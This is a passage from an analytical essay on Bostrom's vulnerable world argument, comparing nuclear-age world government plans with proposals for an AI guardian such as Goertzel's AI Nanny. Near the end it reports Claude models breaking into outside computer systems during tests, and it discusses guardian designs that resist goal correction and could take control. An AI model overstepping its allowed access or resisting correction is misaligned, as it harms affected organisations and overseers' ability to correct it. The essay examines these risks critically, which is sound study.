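Bostrom's inference requires nuclear disarmament to be easier than controlling a black ball. But disarmament may have failed partly because governments didn't want it. Deudney describes an influential school of thought in the nuclear states whose members see these weapons as a source of security. If leaders keep their arsenals because they believe that deterrence keeps the peace, they haven't failed to achieve a shared goal. No government would see the same advantage in letting private citizens make plagues. States might therefore cooperate better against a Type-1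 threat than they have on disarmament, even though that threat would be technically harder to control.

Bostrom anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that a greater danger might produce a greater will to act, but calls that "shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". This is a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't show that states will probably fail, which premise 4 requires.

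The historical record is also incomplete, because nobody can look back on a history that ended in extinction. If 1,000 planets each had a 1.6 per cent annual risk of nuclear war, about 290 would have avoided one after 77 years, the time since the first Soviet test. If another 1,000 each had a 0.1 per cent annual risk, about 930 would have avoided one over the same period. Someone on a planet that had avoided nuclear war would therefore be about three times as likely to be in the safer group as in the more dangerous one.

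Some philosophers would reject the bet if nuclear war killed everyone. Anyone alive would then find a peaceful past, whichever group their planet was in, so that past would not be evidence about the risk. This objection is much weaker for the disasters Bostrom has in mind, because a catastrophe at his threshold would leave 85 per cent of humanity alive to remember it. The absence of such a catastrophe since 1945 is therefore evidence that the yearly risk has not been very high, though odds of three to one are far from conclusive. The same record is poor evidence about extinction and about technologies that don't exist yet.

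States may also manage a risk without abolishing it. A constant annual risk makes catastrophe certain eventually, but if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every 20 years, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 75 per cent, even though the risk never reaches zero. Survival therefore depends on whether states can keep reducing the risk. The cuts in nuclear arsenals after 1986 suggest that they sometimes can, but the end of New START suggests that the cuts may not continue. Relying on gradual reduction would be much more dangerous with a technology that could destroy civilization in a single use, because its annual risk would have to be very low from the start.

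Lewis-Jones also thinks the present order has failed to protect humanity from nuclear war, but he proposes "common security", in which rival powers seek safety together instead of against each other. He concedes that this can succeed only if states come to see it as serving their own national security. A guardian created by agreement would depend on states changing their minds in the same way.

The bad record of governments is also evidence about the guardian, since governments would probably have to build it, pay for it and decide what it could do. States that can't agree on how many warheads to keep would have to hand over all of them. They declined to do this in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The worse their record of cooperation, the more likely it is that one state or a small group would build any guardian. It would then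 probably serve its builders' interests, and some governments have killed millions of their own citizens.

A defender can answer that founding a guardian takes only one agreement, perhaps in the months after a terrible shock, while managing without one takes cooperation year after year. New START shows how easily governments' willingness to cooperate can fade. But a guardian would be just as fragile if its members could leave when they changed their minds, and if they couldn't leave, cautious governments would have a strong reason never to join.

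## What became of the world government plans of the nuclear age?

Within months of the bombing of Hiroshima, many scientists and politicians were arguing that atomic weapons had made a world government necessary. They reasoned, much as Bostrom does, that such a destructive technology required an authority that could control it everywhere. Deudney writes that this thinking dominated the debate about nuclear weapons until about 1960, partly because many people expected a nuclear war soon unless the world order changed.

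The movement's slogan came from *One World or None* (1946), a book of essays, mostly by scientists, that sold about 100,000 copies. Philip Morrison, a physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what one similar bomb would do to New York and estimated that it would kill 300,000 people. Other contributors explained why no defence would work and why the American monopoly would soon end.

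Albert Einstein wrote one of the essays, but he had made a more definite proposal in *The Atlantic* in November 1945. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government with power over all military matters, and to give the secret of the bomb to this government, not to the United Nations. To reduce Soviet distrust, he suggested inviting Moscow to write the first draft of the constitution. He guessed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but would leave enough people and books to rebuild civilization. He admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. That comparison is an early version of the argument's sixth premise, that the guardian would do less harm than it prevents, and Einstein supported it with little more than his own judgment.

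In 1946 Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money to persuade the public that the nuclear danger was real. A Gallup poll that August found 54 per cent of Americans in favour of turning the United Nations into a world government that would control all armed forces, including their own. But in 1947 four leading Soviet scientists publicly told Einstein that a world government would be a cover for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies. He replied politely, but by then he was willing to start a world government without the Soviet Union. The committee stopped its active work within a few years. In 1949 more than a hundred members of the US House of Representatives still sponsored a resolution in favour of world federation, but the movement lost most of its support after the Korean War began in 1950.

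### Russell's threat

The philosopher Bertrand Russell also thought that only a world government could give lasting protection, but he doubted that Stalin would join one willingly, and the United States could force him only while it alone had the bomb. In late 1948 Russell suggested that the United States could threaten the Soviet Union with immediate war to make it accept nuclear disarmament, and he expected the Soviet government to give way. In a 1959 television interview, he accepted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. According to Deudney, the American writer James Burnham went further and proposed using the American nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union quickly and then form a world government.

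Russell's reasoning can be written as a formula. Let q be the chance that the threat leads to war, p the chance of a later war if nobody makes the threat, and k the number of times deadlier the later war would be. The threat reduces expected deaths if q is less than p × k. If a later war was 50 per cent likely and would be ten times as deadly, p × k is 5, so the threat would be worthwhile even if it were certain to start a war. If the later war was only 2 per cent likely but still ten times as deadly, the threat would have to carry less than a 20 per cent risk of war. The conclusion therefore depends on p, which nobody could measure in 1948 and which Russell estimated to be very high.

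The formula also leaves out what would happen after a Soviet surrender, when somebody would have had to inspect a hostile country indefinitely. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The opportunity ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Russell later became one of the best-known campaigners for nuclear disarmament.

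### Constitutions for the world

Other people tried to design a government that states might join by consent. Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago, led a committee that published a *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* in 1948. It described a federal republic with an elected assembly, a president, a supreme court and a "Tribune of the People" to speak for minorities. A "Chamber of Guardians", consisting of the president and six members of the legislative council, would control the armed forces. Deudney calls this approach "maximal" federalism because the committee wanted a full democratic state that would also pursue justice. Minimal federalists wanted a world state that had a monopoly of nuclear weapons and only kept the peace.

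The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn were closer to the minimal view. In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), they rewrote the United Nations Charter article by article. All countries would disarm completely over ten years, by a tenth each year, while a UN peace force of 200,000 to 600,000 professionals replaced their militaries. They proposed recruiting this force mainly from smaller countries to keep any great power from capturing it.

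Clark and Sohn's general idea came surprisingly close to official policy. In 1961 American and Soviet negotiators, John McCloy and Valerian Zorin, agreed on principles for complete disarmament under a UN peace force. But they couldn't agree on inspection. The Americans wanted to check the weapons each side still had, while the Soviets would allow inspectors to check only the weapons each side gave up. Inspectors who watched a country destroy 100 missiles wouldn't learn how many others it had hidden, but a full count would reveal the locations of the remaining missiles to an enemy.

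### What the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed

The most serious attempt to deal with this problem had come fifteen years earlier. In January 1946 the US government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The committee asked five consultants to study the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. The group produced what is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

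In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants (1946) first considered letting every country develop atomic energy while inspectors made sure that nobody built bombs. They concluded unanimously that this would fail. Peaceful and military programmes use much the same mines, plants and materials, so a government could prepare for war while doing nothing visibly illegal. A single plant for separating uranium isotopes would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as instruments. Good scientists wouldn't want such a dreary job, and inspectors with no research of their own might not recognize a plant that worked on a new principle. A country that suspected its rivals of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

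Their alternative was an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous parts of the industry and carry them out itself.

| Activity | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | Only the Authority |
| Separating uranium isotopes and producing plutonium | Only the Authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | Only the Authority |
| Running power reactors | Countries, under licence, with frequent visits |
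| Running small research reactors | Countries, under licence, with little inspection |

Letting only the Authority mine uranium makes violations much easier to detect, because any other uranium mine is illegal whatever its owner intends. If countries could also mine it for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out where every tonne went. The scheme depends on uranium being the only natural material that can start a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

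Their other technical judgments held up less well. They hoped to lease national reactors "denatured" fuel, mixed with isotopes that would make it hard to use in a bomb, but plutonium turned out to be difficult to spoil in this way. They also thought that nobody would be able to maintain the sun's fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States set off a fusion explosion in 1952. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, but only because a hydrogen bomb happened to need a fission bomb to trigger it.

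The change to international control would take several steps:

1. The United States would reveal enough theory for other governments to judge the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this might save a capable rival up to a year in building a bomb.
2. Countries would ratify a charter, and the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them.
3. The Authority would take over the American plants and build similar ones elsewhere.
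4. At a late stage, it would receive the knowledge needed to make bombs.

The consultants left open when the United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would be in a favourable position because the plants on its soil would remain there. The consultants saw this as a selling point at home, but it could hardly have reassured Moscow.

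Barnard and colleagues also considered how to prevent misuse of the Authority. They proposed oversight by a body within the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, and wanted to distribute plants and stockpiles so that no country had an advantage. They assumed that the Authority's guards could never hold a plant against the country around it. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would at least know at once and would have plants of their own. The Authority was therefore much weaker than a global guardian. It would give warning, but protection would ultimately depend on other states arming themselves in reply. This made the Authority less dangerous to its members, but also unable to stop a determined great power.

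### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the idea of an international owner but thought the owner needed the power to punish. In his speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for countries that broke the agreement. Offences would include possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing the Authority's plants and interfering with its work.

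Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto any punishment, but Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic cases. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be no time for a long debate. According to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, delegates who listened warmly to his speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

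He also fixed the order of disarmament. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the Authority its full technical knowledge only after countries had agreed on a system of control and punishment and put it into effective operation. This promise was less firm than it sounded. In a discussion recorded by the State Department, Admiral Turner worried that the public believed the United States had agreed to destroy its bombs. Baruch's associate John Hancock said that they hadn't yet decided whether there should be any bombs in the world, which raised the question of how anyone would deal with a violator without them.

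Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks first, with control to come later.

Each order of steps favored the country that proposed it. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs, and Gromyko's required the United States to give up its bombs without any way to check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Exchanging concessions in small steps could reduce the problem but not remove it, because a country can't take back knowledge it has shared, and someone has to give up the last bomb.

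### Why each side refused

In January 1946, before either plan existed, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946) explained the difficulty with such plans in a top-secret memorandum. They wrote that no inspection system could be perfect in a world of sovereign states, and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the material in an industry able to make 1,000 bombs, the missing 1 per cent would be enough for ten, roughly the size of the American arsenal in mid-1946. A country with ten bombs might be able to dominate the world if every other country had disarmed.

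The Joint Chiefs considered copying the system for controlling narcotics, in which countries inspect themselves and an international body checks their work. They rejected it because anyone willing to pay could still buy illegal drugs all over the world. They also considered giving the Security Council a pool of atomic bombs, but the Council had no territory to keep them on, and whichever country stored them would have "ready-made surprise weapons". They thought the final solution was a world state in which all nations gave up part of their sovereignty, though they considered it "as yet apparently unattainable". Until then, they wrote, the United States should not destroy its bombs.

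Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, describes how the remaining American support faded. In February 1946 a radio reporter revealed that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic secrets. Truman and his advisers then could not tolerate the risk of handing over their weapons and later discovering a secret Soviet bomb. In Craig's view, they had effectively given up on international control before Baruch spoke, and the Baruch Plan served mainly to make Moscow responsible for the failure. Washington knew that the Soviet Union already had an atomic project, so if the Soviets had accepted the plan, they might immediately have faced punishment they couldn't veto.

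Craig thinks that Stalin mainly wanted to know who would run the new agency. Only the United States could have supplied most of its experts, or the forces to invade a country that broke the rules, so an agency with real power over atomic weapons would have been an American one regardless of its charter. The final vote gave Stalin some reason to worry about being outvoted. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan on 30 December, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, but Baruch wanted to remove that veto.

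Fear of American control was probably not the only Soviet reason. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the delegation complained that the Soviet position looked weak because the government seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin soon approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but he may have been more interested in improving his argument than in reaching an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

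The Baruch Plan was "a dead letter" by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, although diplomats debated it into 1948.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure overdetermined, because the two governments distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected different things from an agreement. They also warn that this one case doesn't prove that any such plan must fail, especially one between governments that trust each other more. But some conditions in 1946 were unusually good. Only one country had atomic bombs, it had very few, the two main powers had just fought on the same side, and people had seen what the weapon did to two cities. A later attempt to control a dangerous technology may not have those advantages.

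Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude, more hopefully, that proposals normally seen as extreme can become official policy when a technology frightens people enough. Support for these proposals may be fragile, and some of it may be cynical.

### Niebuhr and Morgenthau

In *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that the movement misunderstood how governments arise. Nobody can create a government by declaring one, he argued, and a government has only a limited ability to unite a divided people. Police can deal with a few criminals because most citizens already accept the law. If half the population rejects it, the police become one side in a civil war. Niebuhr pointed out that the American states had fought a war together before they adopted their constitution, whereas the world had no common enemy and very little common loyalty.

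Supporters of the Chicago constitution replied that institutions also help to create a community, since people who live under the same laws gradually come to see each other as fellow citizens. This is partly true, but the process takes time, and the supporters were saying that there was very little. Niebuhr allowed that tyranny can sometimes impose a government without a community, so his objection applies to a guardian founded by consent. If he was right, a guardian that arrived quickly would probably rule by force.

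Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential scholars of international relations, changed his mind about world government. In 1947 he described a world state as a potential "totalitarian monster". Ten years later, he told a Senate subcommittee that complete disarmament would amount to establishing a world government, because only such a government could make sure nobody cheated. By 1960, with hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles in service, he had concluded that national sovereignties must merge into one world state with a monopoly on the most destructive weapons.

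Morgenthau didn't campaign for a world state, and scholars disagree about why. Deudney says that Morgenthau thought one impossible until people identified with the world as they do with their nations, which is close to Niebuhr's view. Craig emphasizes the Cold War, saying Morgenthau believed that the superpowers would have to settle their struggle for power before either could accept an authority above itself, and that the only shortcuts were surrender and conquest.

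The Cold War ended peacefully about thirty years later, and the two countries greatly reduced their arsenals, but neither tried to set up a world state. Although a settlement between rivals makes a common authority easier to create, it also removes much of the fear that made people want one.

### A world state or mutual restraint?

Craig defends Morgenthau's 1960 conclusion, arguing that only a "Weberian" world state can reliably end the danger of nuclear war. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force. Craig takes his account of a world state from the political scientist Alexander Wendt's *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). Such a state would need a monopoly of force, acceptance of that force as legitimate, sovereignty over its members, and the ability to act as a single body. Craig concentrates on the monopoly of major weapons. If one great power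 kept its nuclear arsenal, the world government couldn't compel it to obey, and the two might go to war.

Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons are incompatible with anarchy between states, but he rejects a world state. Craig reports that this is partly because Deudney thinks people need protection from governments as well as from wars. States have often killed their own citizens, which Deudney calls "death by state". A tyrannical world state might do so without limit, because there would be no outside power to restrain it or take in refugees.

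His alternative is "negarchy", an order in which members restrain one another so thoroughly that none rules the others or is free to attack them. His historical model is the United States before the Civil War, when the states kept their own militias and the federal government had only a small army. He thinks a global order could go further because it would have no foreign enemies. That would remove the usual reason for a government to maintain a large army, which it might then turn on its people.

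Deudney's proposed nuclear union would forbid everyone, including its own institutions, from keeping nuclear weapons deployed. Countries would keep only the ability to rebuild them, at heavily protected sites that all members could monitor. This directly answers the Joint Chiefs' problem with 99 per cent inspection, because a country that hid ten bombs would know that its victims could rearm. Several authorities would have to approve any use of nuclear weapons, and members would keep an explicit right to leave.

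But rearming would take time, and a few hidden bombs might do terrible damage first. The right to leave protects members against tyranny, but it would also let a future aggressor withdraw and prepare for war. The American model isn't entirely encouraging either, since eleven states tried to leave and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people.

Craig's objection is that negarchy would in practice be American rule. In an article with John Ikenberry, Deudney had called for the worldwide triumph of liberal democracy with strong American leadership. China and Russia would refuse to join such a regime for the same reason that Stalin refused the Baruch Plan. The regime would then need nuclear weapons to defend itself against them, and the world would again be divided between nuclear-armed rivals. If they did join, somebody would still have to search every country for hidden bombs and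 stop their owners from using them. Craig doubts that an institution could do this without acquiring most of the powers of a state. He is also sure that the United States wouldn't disarm if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the regime.

I think Craig's argument about American leadership works against the article co-written with Ikenberry but less well against the nuclear union itself, which needn't belong to any one country. His point about hidden bombs is harder to answer. But his own proposal has a similar weakness. He wants the great powers to create a world state through compromise, before a nuclear war, and he accepts that they won't join if one of them controls it. He doesn't explain how they could be sure that none of them would. A state strong enough to disarm the United States and China would be extremely valuable to whoever controlled it, so the great powers would compete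 to control it instead of competing in weapons.

The plans of the period proposed several ways to keep the controlling institution in check. Clark and Sohn relied on soldiers from small countries, the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants on an even distribution of nuclear plants, and Deudney on shared decisions and a right to leave. Each measure would make it harder for one government to capture the institution, but most would also make it harder for the institution to act against a great power, which is the main thing Craig wants it to do. Morgenthau asked in 1960 how a supranational institution could control atomic power without a "universal tyranny", and Craig ends his article by calling for more thought about that question.

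### Would a guardian against other technologies face the same problems?

Some of the technical advantages that made control easier in 1946 were specific to nuclear weapons. Deudney estimates that all the world's separated plutonium and bomb-usable uranium would fill a school gymnasium, and the material gives off detectable radiation. Nobody could control biology by owning its raw materials, because living things grow from common materials and can reproduce. Bostrom's "easy nukes" would be the case the consultants were glad to avoid, in which weapons could be made from something as common as clay or iron. An authority facing such weapons would have to watch people instead of mines, so it would need far more intrusive powers than those Stalin and Truman refused to grant.

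Zaidi and Dafoe find similar differences between nuclear technology and AI. Private companies lead AI development, AI has uses throughout the economy, and its supply chain looks harder to control without disrupting ordinary industry. They also note that a country gains little from additional nuclear weapons once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack, while they see no obvious point at which further progress in AI stops giving an advantage. If they are right, a government would find it harder to accept a limit on AI than a limit on warheads.

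The same political problem arises whenever one side is ahead in a dangerous technology. That side will want controls in place before it gives up its lead, and its rivals will want it to give up the lead first. The rivals will also ask who appoints the inspectors and who can overrule them.

Another difference is that the superpowers could deter each other. Craig thinks they lost interest in world government after the crises of the early 1960s partly because deterrence was an easier way to avoid war, since it didn't require them to trust anyone. The threat of retaliation wouldn't deter individuals who had the weapon and didn't mind dying. Since governments would also have more reason to cooperate against such people than to give up their own arsenals, the failure in 1946 is only moderate evidence about how they would respond.

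The predictions of early nuclear war were wrong. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, for example, said in 1960 that some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. Even if the risk of nuclear war from 1946 had been only a constant 50 per cent per decade, the chance of eight decades without one would have been one in 256. Either the risk was lower from the start or it fell as governments learned to manage it. Arms control and the fear that the scientists spread may have helped to reduce it, and the near misses are a reason to doubt that it was ever negligible.

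Experts also underestimated how quickly the bomb would spread. The Joint Chiefs thought that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years to build one with foreign help in obtaining equipment, and 15 to 20 without it. The Soviet Union tested one less than four years later. So the people who argued for world government were right that the technology would spread quickly, but wrong to think that states couldn't live with it for long. The second mistake could have been disastrous if American leaders had followed Russell's advice, because they would have risked a war in 1948 to prevent one that still hasn't happened.

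## Why would the guardian be an AI?

The plans of the 1940s and 1950s all put people in charge of the new authority, and every great power wanted to know whose people they would be. Premise 5 of the vulnerable world argument, that a sufficiently capable AI could supply the policing and governance that human institutions won't, seems to avoid that question. But the premise needs its own support, because people might be unable to protect themselves from their inventions and also unable to invent something that would protect them.

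### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an AI that would keep the world under control while people prepared for the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than humans would start to transform everything. He thought nobody yet knew how to make that go well, and he feared that some other technology would cause a disaster first. His "AI Nanny" would have:

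- general intelligence above the human level, perhaps by as much as humans exceed apes
- connections to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and offline
- control of a huge number of robots, and links to robot factories, self-driving cars and buildings
- an explicit set of goals, and a design that makes it choose the actions it calculates will best achieve them

Programmers would fix the Nanny's goals in advance. Strong inhibitions would keep it from changing them, from rapidly altering its own intelligence, and from doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its goals. Within 200 years, it would have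 to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves once the children have grown up. The comparison doesn't quite fit, since power would pass to another machine and not back to people. He admitted that the 200-year term was arbitrary and suggested people could launch the Nanny again if they still hadn't solved the hard problems. He also allowed for a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

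His argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
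5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

He considers the first four likely but uncertain, and the fifth a value judgment. The evidence on whether destruction is getting easier is mixed, as the trials of AI in biology showed. His claim that people are losing the ability to monitor technology is also hard to reconcile with his reply, later in the same essay, to critics who think worldwide surveillance is too hard to build. He tells them that surveillance technology is advancing extremely fast. If so, human institutions could use it too.

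Goertzel's most important claim is that a Nanny would be comparatively easy to build. He argues that an AI that keeps redesigning itself might lose its original goals, while the Nanny would stay roughly the same. That does remove one difficult problem. But according to a survey of such schemes by Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Somebody would still have to state the right goals and check that the machine had them. Goertzel concedes that there is no perfect way to state them precisely. His comparison with apes suggests that checking would be even harder, because no ape could find out what a human was really trying to do.

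He also considers what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after people had switched the Nanny on, when it was too late to undo the mistake, but his only answer is "Oops."

### A guardian that must never fail

A 2024 proposal for a superintelligent "Guardian AI" makes the stronger claim that human brains are biologically incapable of eliminating existential risks. An existential catastrophe leaves no chance to learn from it, so people would have to eliminate every such risk in advance and without error. This would mean foreseeing all possible dangers, developing defences before they were needed, watching the whole world continuously, and having the power to remove any threat. According to the proposal, police officers with artificially enhanced minds might manage this, but the enhancement technology would arrive too late. AI is developing faster than biotechnology and nanotechnology,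 so a guardian could be ready in time.

The proposal has two conditions, which people would probably have to meet by 2030. Researchers must first solve alignment, so that the AI reliably does what people intend. Governments must also create an institution with authority above national law to appoint the AI and instruct it. The guardian would then cap the intelligence of every other AI and every human, so that nothing could overpower it.

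The demand for perfection favours an AI less than it seems to. No intelligence could foresee everything, since some facts about nature can be discovered only through experiments and some future choices depend on people who haven't been born. An AI would therefore fall short of perfection too. Under a more realistic standard, such as a 1 per cent risk of devastation per century, it is not obvious that human institutions would fail.

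The demand that we never take even one chance of catastrophe also counts against building the guardian. People might permanently lose control of a superintelligence given such power, a risk acknowledged in the proposal. The demand would therefore forbid switching the guardian on until its makers were certain it was aligned, and nobody has explained how they could become certain.

### From surveillance network to singleton

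More modest designs exist. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) starts from the point that making one AI safe does not protect against a dangerous AI that somebody else builds. It discusses the AI Nanny as one way to cover every AI in the world, and distinguishes four levels of it.

| Level | How it would work | Must the AI rule? |
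|---|---|---|
| Surveillance network | Enforces a ban on self-improving AI without much intelligence of its own | No, people could write the ban and decide how to enforce it |
| Data-driven AI | Draws on vast stored knowledge, and comes from a large international project | No, it could advise an international body |
| AI police | A network of specialized AIs controls self-improving AIs and other dangers | No, if people authorize what it does |
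| Full AI Nanny | Goertzel's design, far more intelligent than people | Yes |

Turchin and colleagues mention an "AI king", a variant of the data-driven system that would use a computer copy of a human mind running much faster than a brain. They hope that some system might be strong enough to control dangerous research but weak enough for people to control. Whether such a system is possible depends on its opponents, because a determined AI laboratory could easily outwit any system that people could easily outwit.

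Any of these could belong to a singleton, but a singleton can also exist without a machine or government at the top. Bostrom includes a world in which all advanced cultures share essentially the same values, and one in which a moral code has spread everywhere because its followers favour each other, putting anyone who stays out at a disadvantage. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a wasteful race to colonize space.

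Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, states and international organizations. The trend is less clear than it sounds, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now largely because empires broke up. The trend also gives no reason to favour an AI. But Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large bureaucracy, or as eager to expand its powers. An AI might have strengths that no bureaucracy has.

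### What could an AI do that an institution couldn't?

AI can monitor far more activity than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity after discovering that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per record, human reviewers would have needed about 380 working years.

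Anthropic needed AI to do this, but it didn't need to put an AI in charge, since people chose what to look for and notified the organizations affected. Reading quickly also doesn't guarantee a complete search. An earlier search missed a whole set of records, including one real break-in, and the company found them only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. A guardian with nobody outside it to check its work would not have had that reason to look again.

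Speed is a better reason to let an AI decide. Governments may be too slow, especially if AI drives a century of technological progress in just a few years, as Forethought thinks possible. But much of their delay comes from negotiating, which they could do beforehand. A treaty could authorize a small international staff to act at once in defined emergencies. If someone is assembling a weapon, the police also have to reach them, so a faster decision saves only part of the response time.

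Some attacks, especially those by other AIs on computer networks, would leave no time for a human decision. An institution could let software respond to these automatically while keeping control of everything else. The software could take steps that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a laboratory from the internet, but would need a person's approval for arrests or the use of force. Delay can also be useful. Stanislav Petrov had time to question a false satellite warning of a missile attack, which a system that retaliated within seconds would not have allowed.

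An AI ruler's clearest advantage would be in keeping commitments. Governments change their policies, and a new president can abandon a treaty that the last one signed. An AI with fixed goals might keep a commitment for two centuries, which would let rival states disarm without worrying about each other's next election. A human institution with good tools can't fully match this, because whoever controls the tools can change the policy.

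The advantage is dangerous for the same reason. People who can overrule the AI can make it break its commitments, but without that power they can't correct its mistakes. Goertzel wants the Nanny to resist changing its goals but also to consider that it may have misunderstood them. This could correct misreadings if the Nanny agreed with its critics, but it wouldn't help if the goals themselves were wrong. Other states would also need a way to verify the goals, since a commitment they couldn't check would hardly persuade them to give up their weapons.

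An AI also has no country, family or money of its own to favor. Goertzel argues that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. But an AI gets its goals from people who do have private interests. When critics worried that the developers would secretly make the Nanny obey only them, Goertzel answered that they would have a good reason not to, since rivals who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. He also suggested building it openly, through an international and democratic process. Openness is the better answer, although it makes the AI's impartiality depend on the impartiality of a human institution.

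Goertzel, who proposed the AI Nanny, has since become more worried about this problem. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), he complains that the leading companies confuse an AI aligned with its developer with one aligned with humanity. He now warns against a single sovereign and wants an open, decentralized network under a "constitutional collective", though he has an interest in this conclusion because he is building such a network himself.

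### Could the guardian itself be the catastrophe?

A superintelligence powerful enough to protect the world could also destroy it, so it might itself be a black ball. Suppose civilization faces a 20 per cent risk of devastation this century, and a working guardian would reduce that to 2 per cent. If the guardian has a 25 per cent chance of devastating civilization, building it raises the total risk to 26.5 per cent.

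If somebody will build superintelligence anyway, as some people expect, the guardian's makers wouldn't be adding all of that 25 per cent. But a guardian would be unusually dangerous even among superintelligent AIs, because its makers would deliberately give it surveillance, robots and power over governments. Under the 2024 proposal, it would also weaken every other mind that might stop it.

When to build the guardian also depends on these risks. If the outside danger is 0.2 per cent a year, a ten-year wait adds about 2 percentage points of risk, and reducing the guardian's own risk from 25 to 23 per cent would be enough to offset that. If the outside danger is 5 per cent a year, civilization has a 40 per cent chance of devastation during the wait, which is more risk than waiting could remove even if it made the guardian perfectly safe. So the argument for hurrying requires both a very dangerous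 world and a guardian that is already fairly safe.

Goertzel was optimistic about safety partly because he expected to write the system's goals into it explicitly. He conceded that this might be harder with a design modelled closely on the human brain, whose builders had a weak understanding of how it represented things. Today's leading models are large neural networks that their developers only partly understand, so although they aren't copies of brains, they are closer to this harder case than to the one he expected.

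Current assessments are mildly reassuring about these models but much less so about a guardian. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". It listed as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed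 or redacted the review but did neither.

A guardian has to be extremely capable to do its job, so limited ability can't make it safe. The reviewers were reassured most by the models' limited ability, and a guardian's safety would have to rest on the alignment training and safeguards that reassured them less. The models' limits may not last long anyway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

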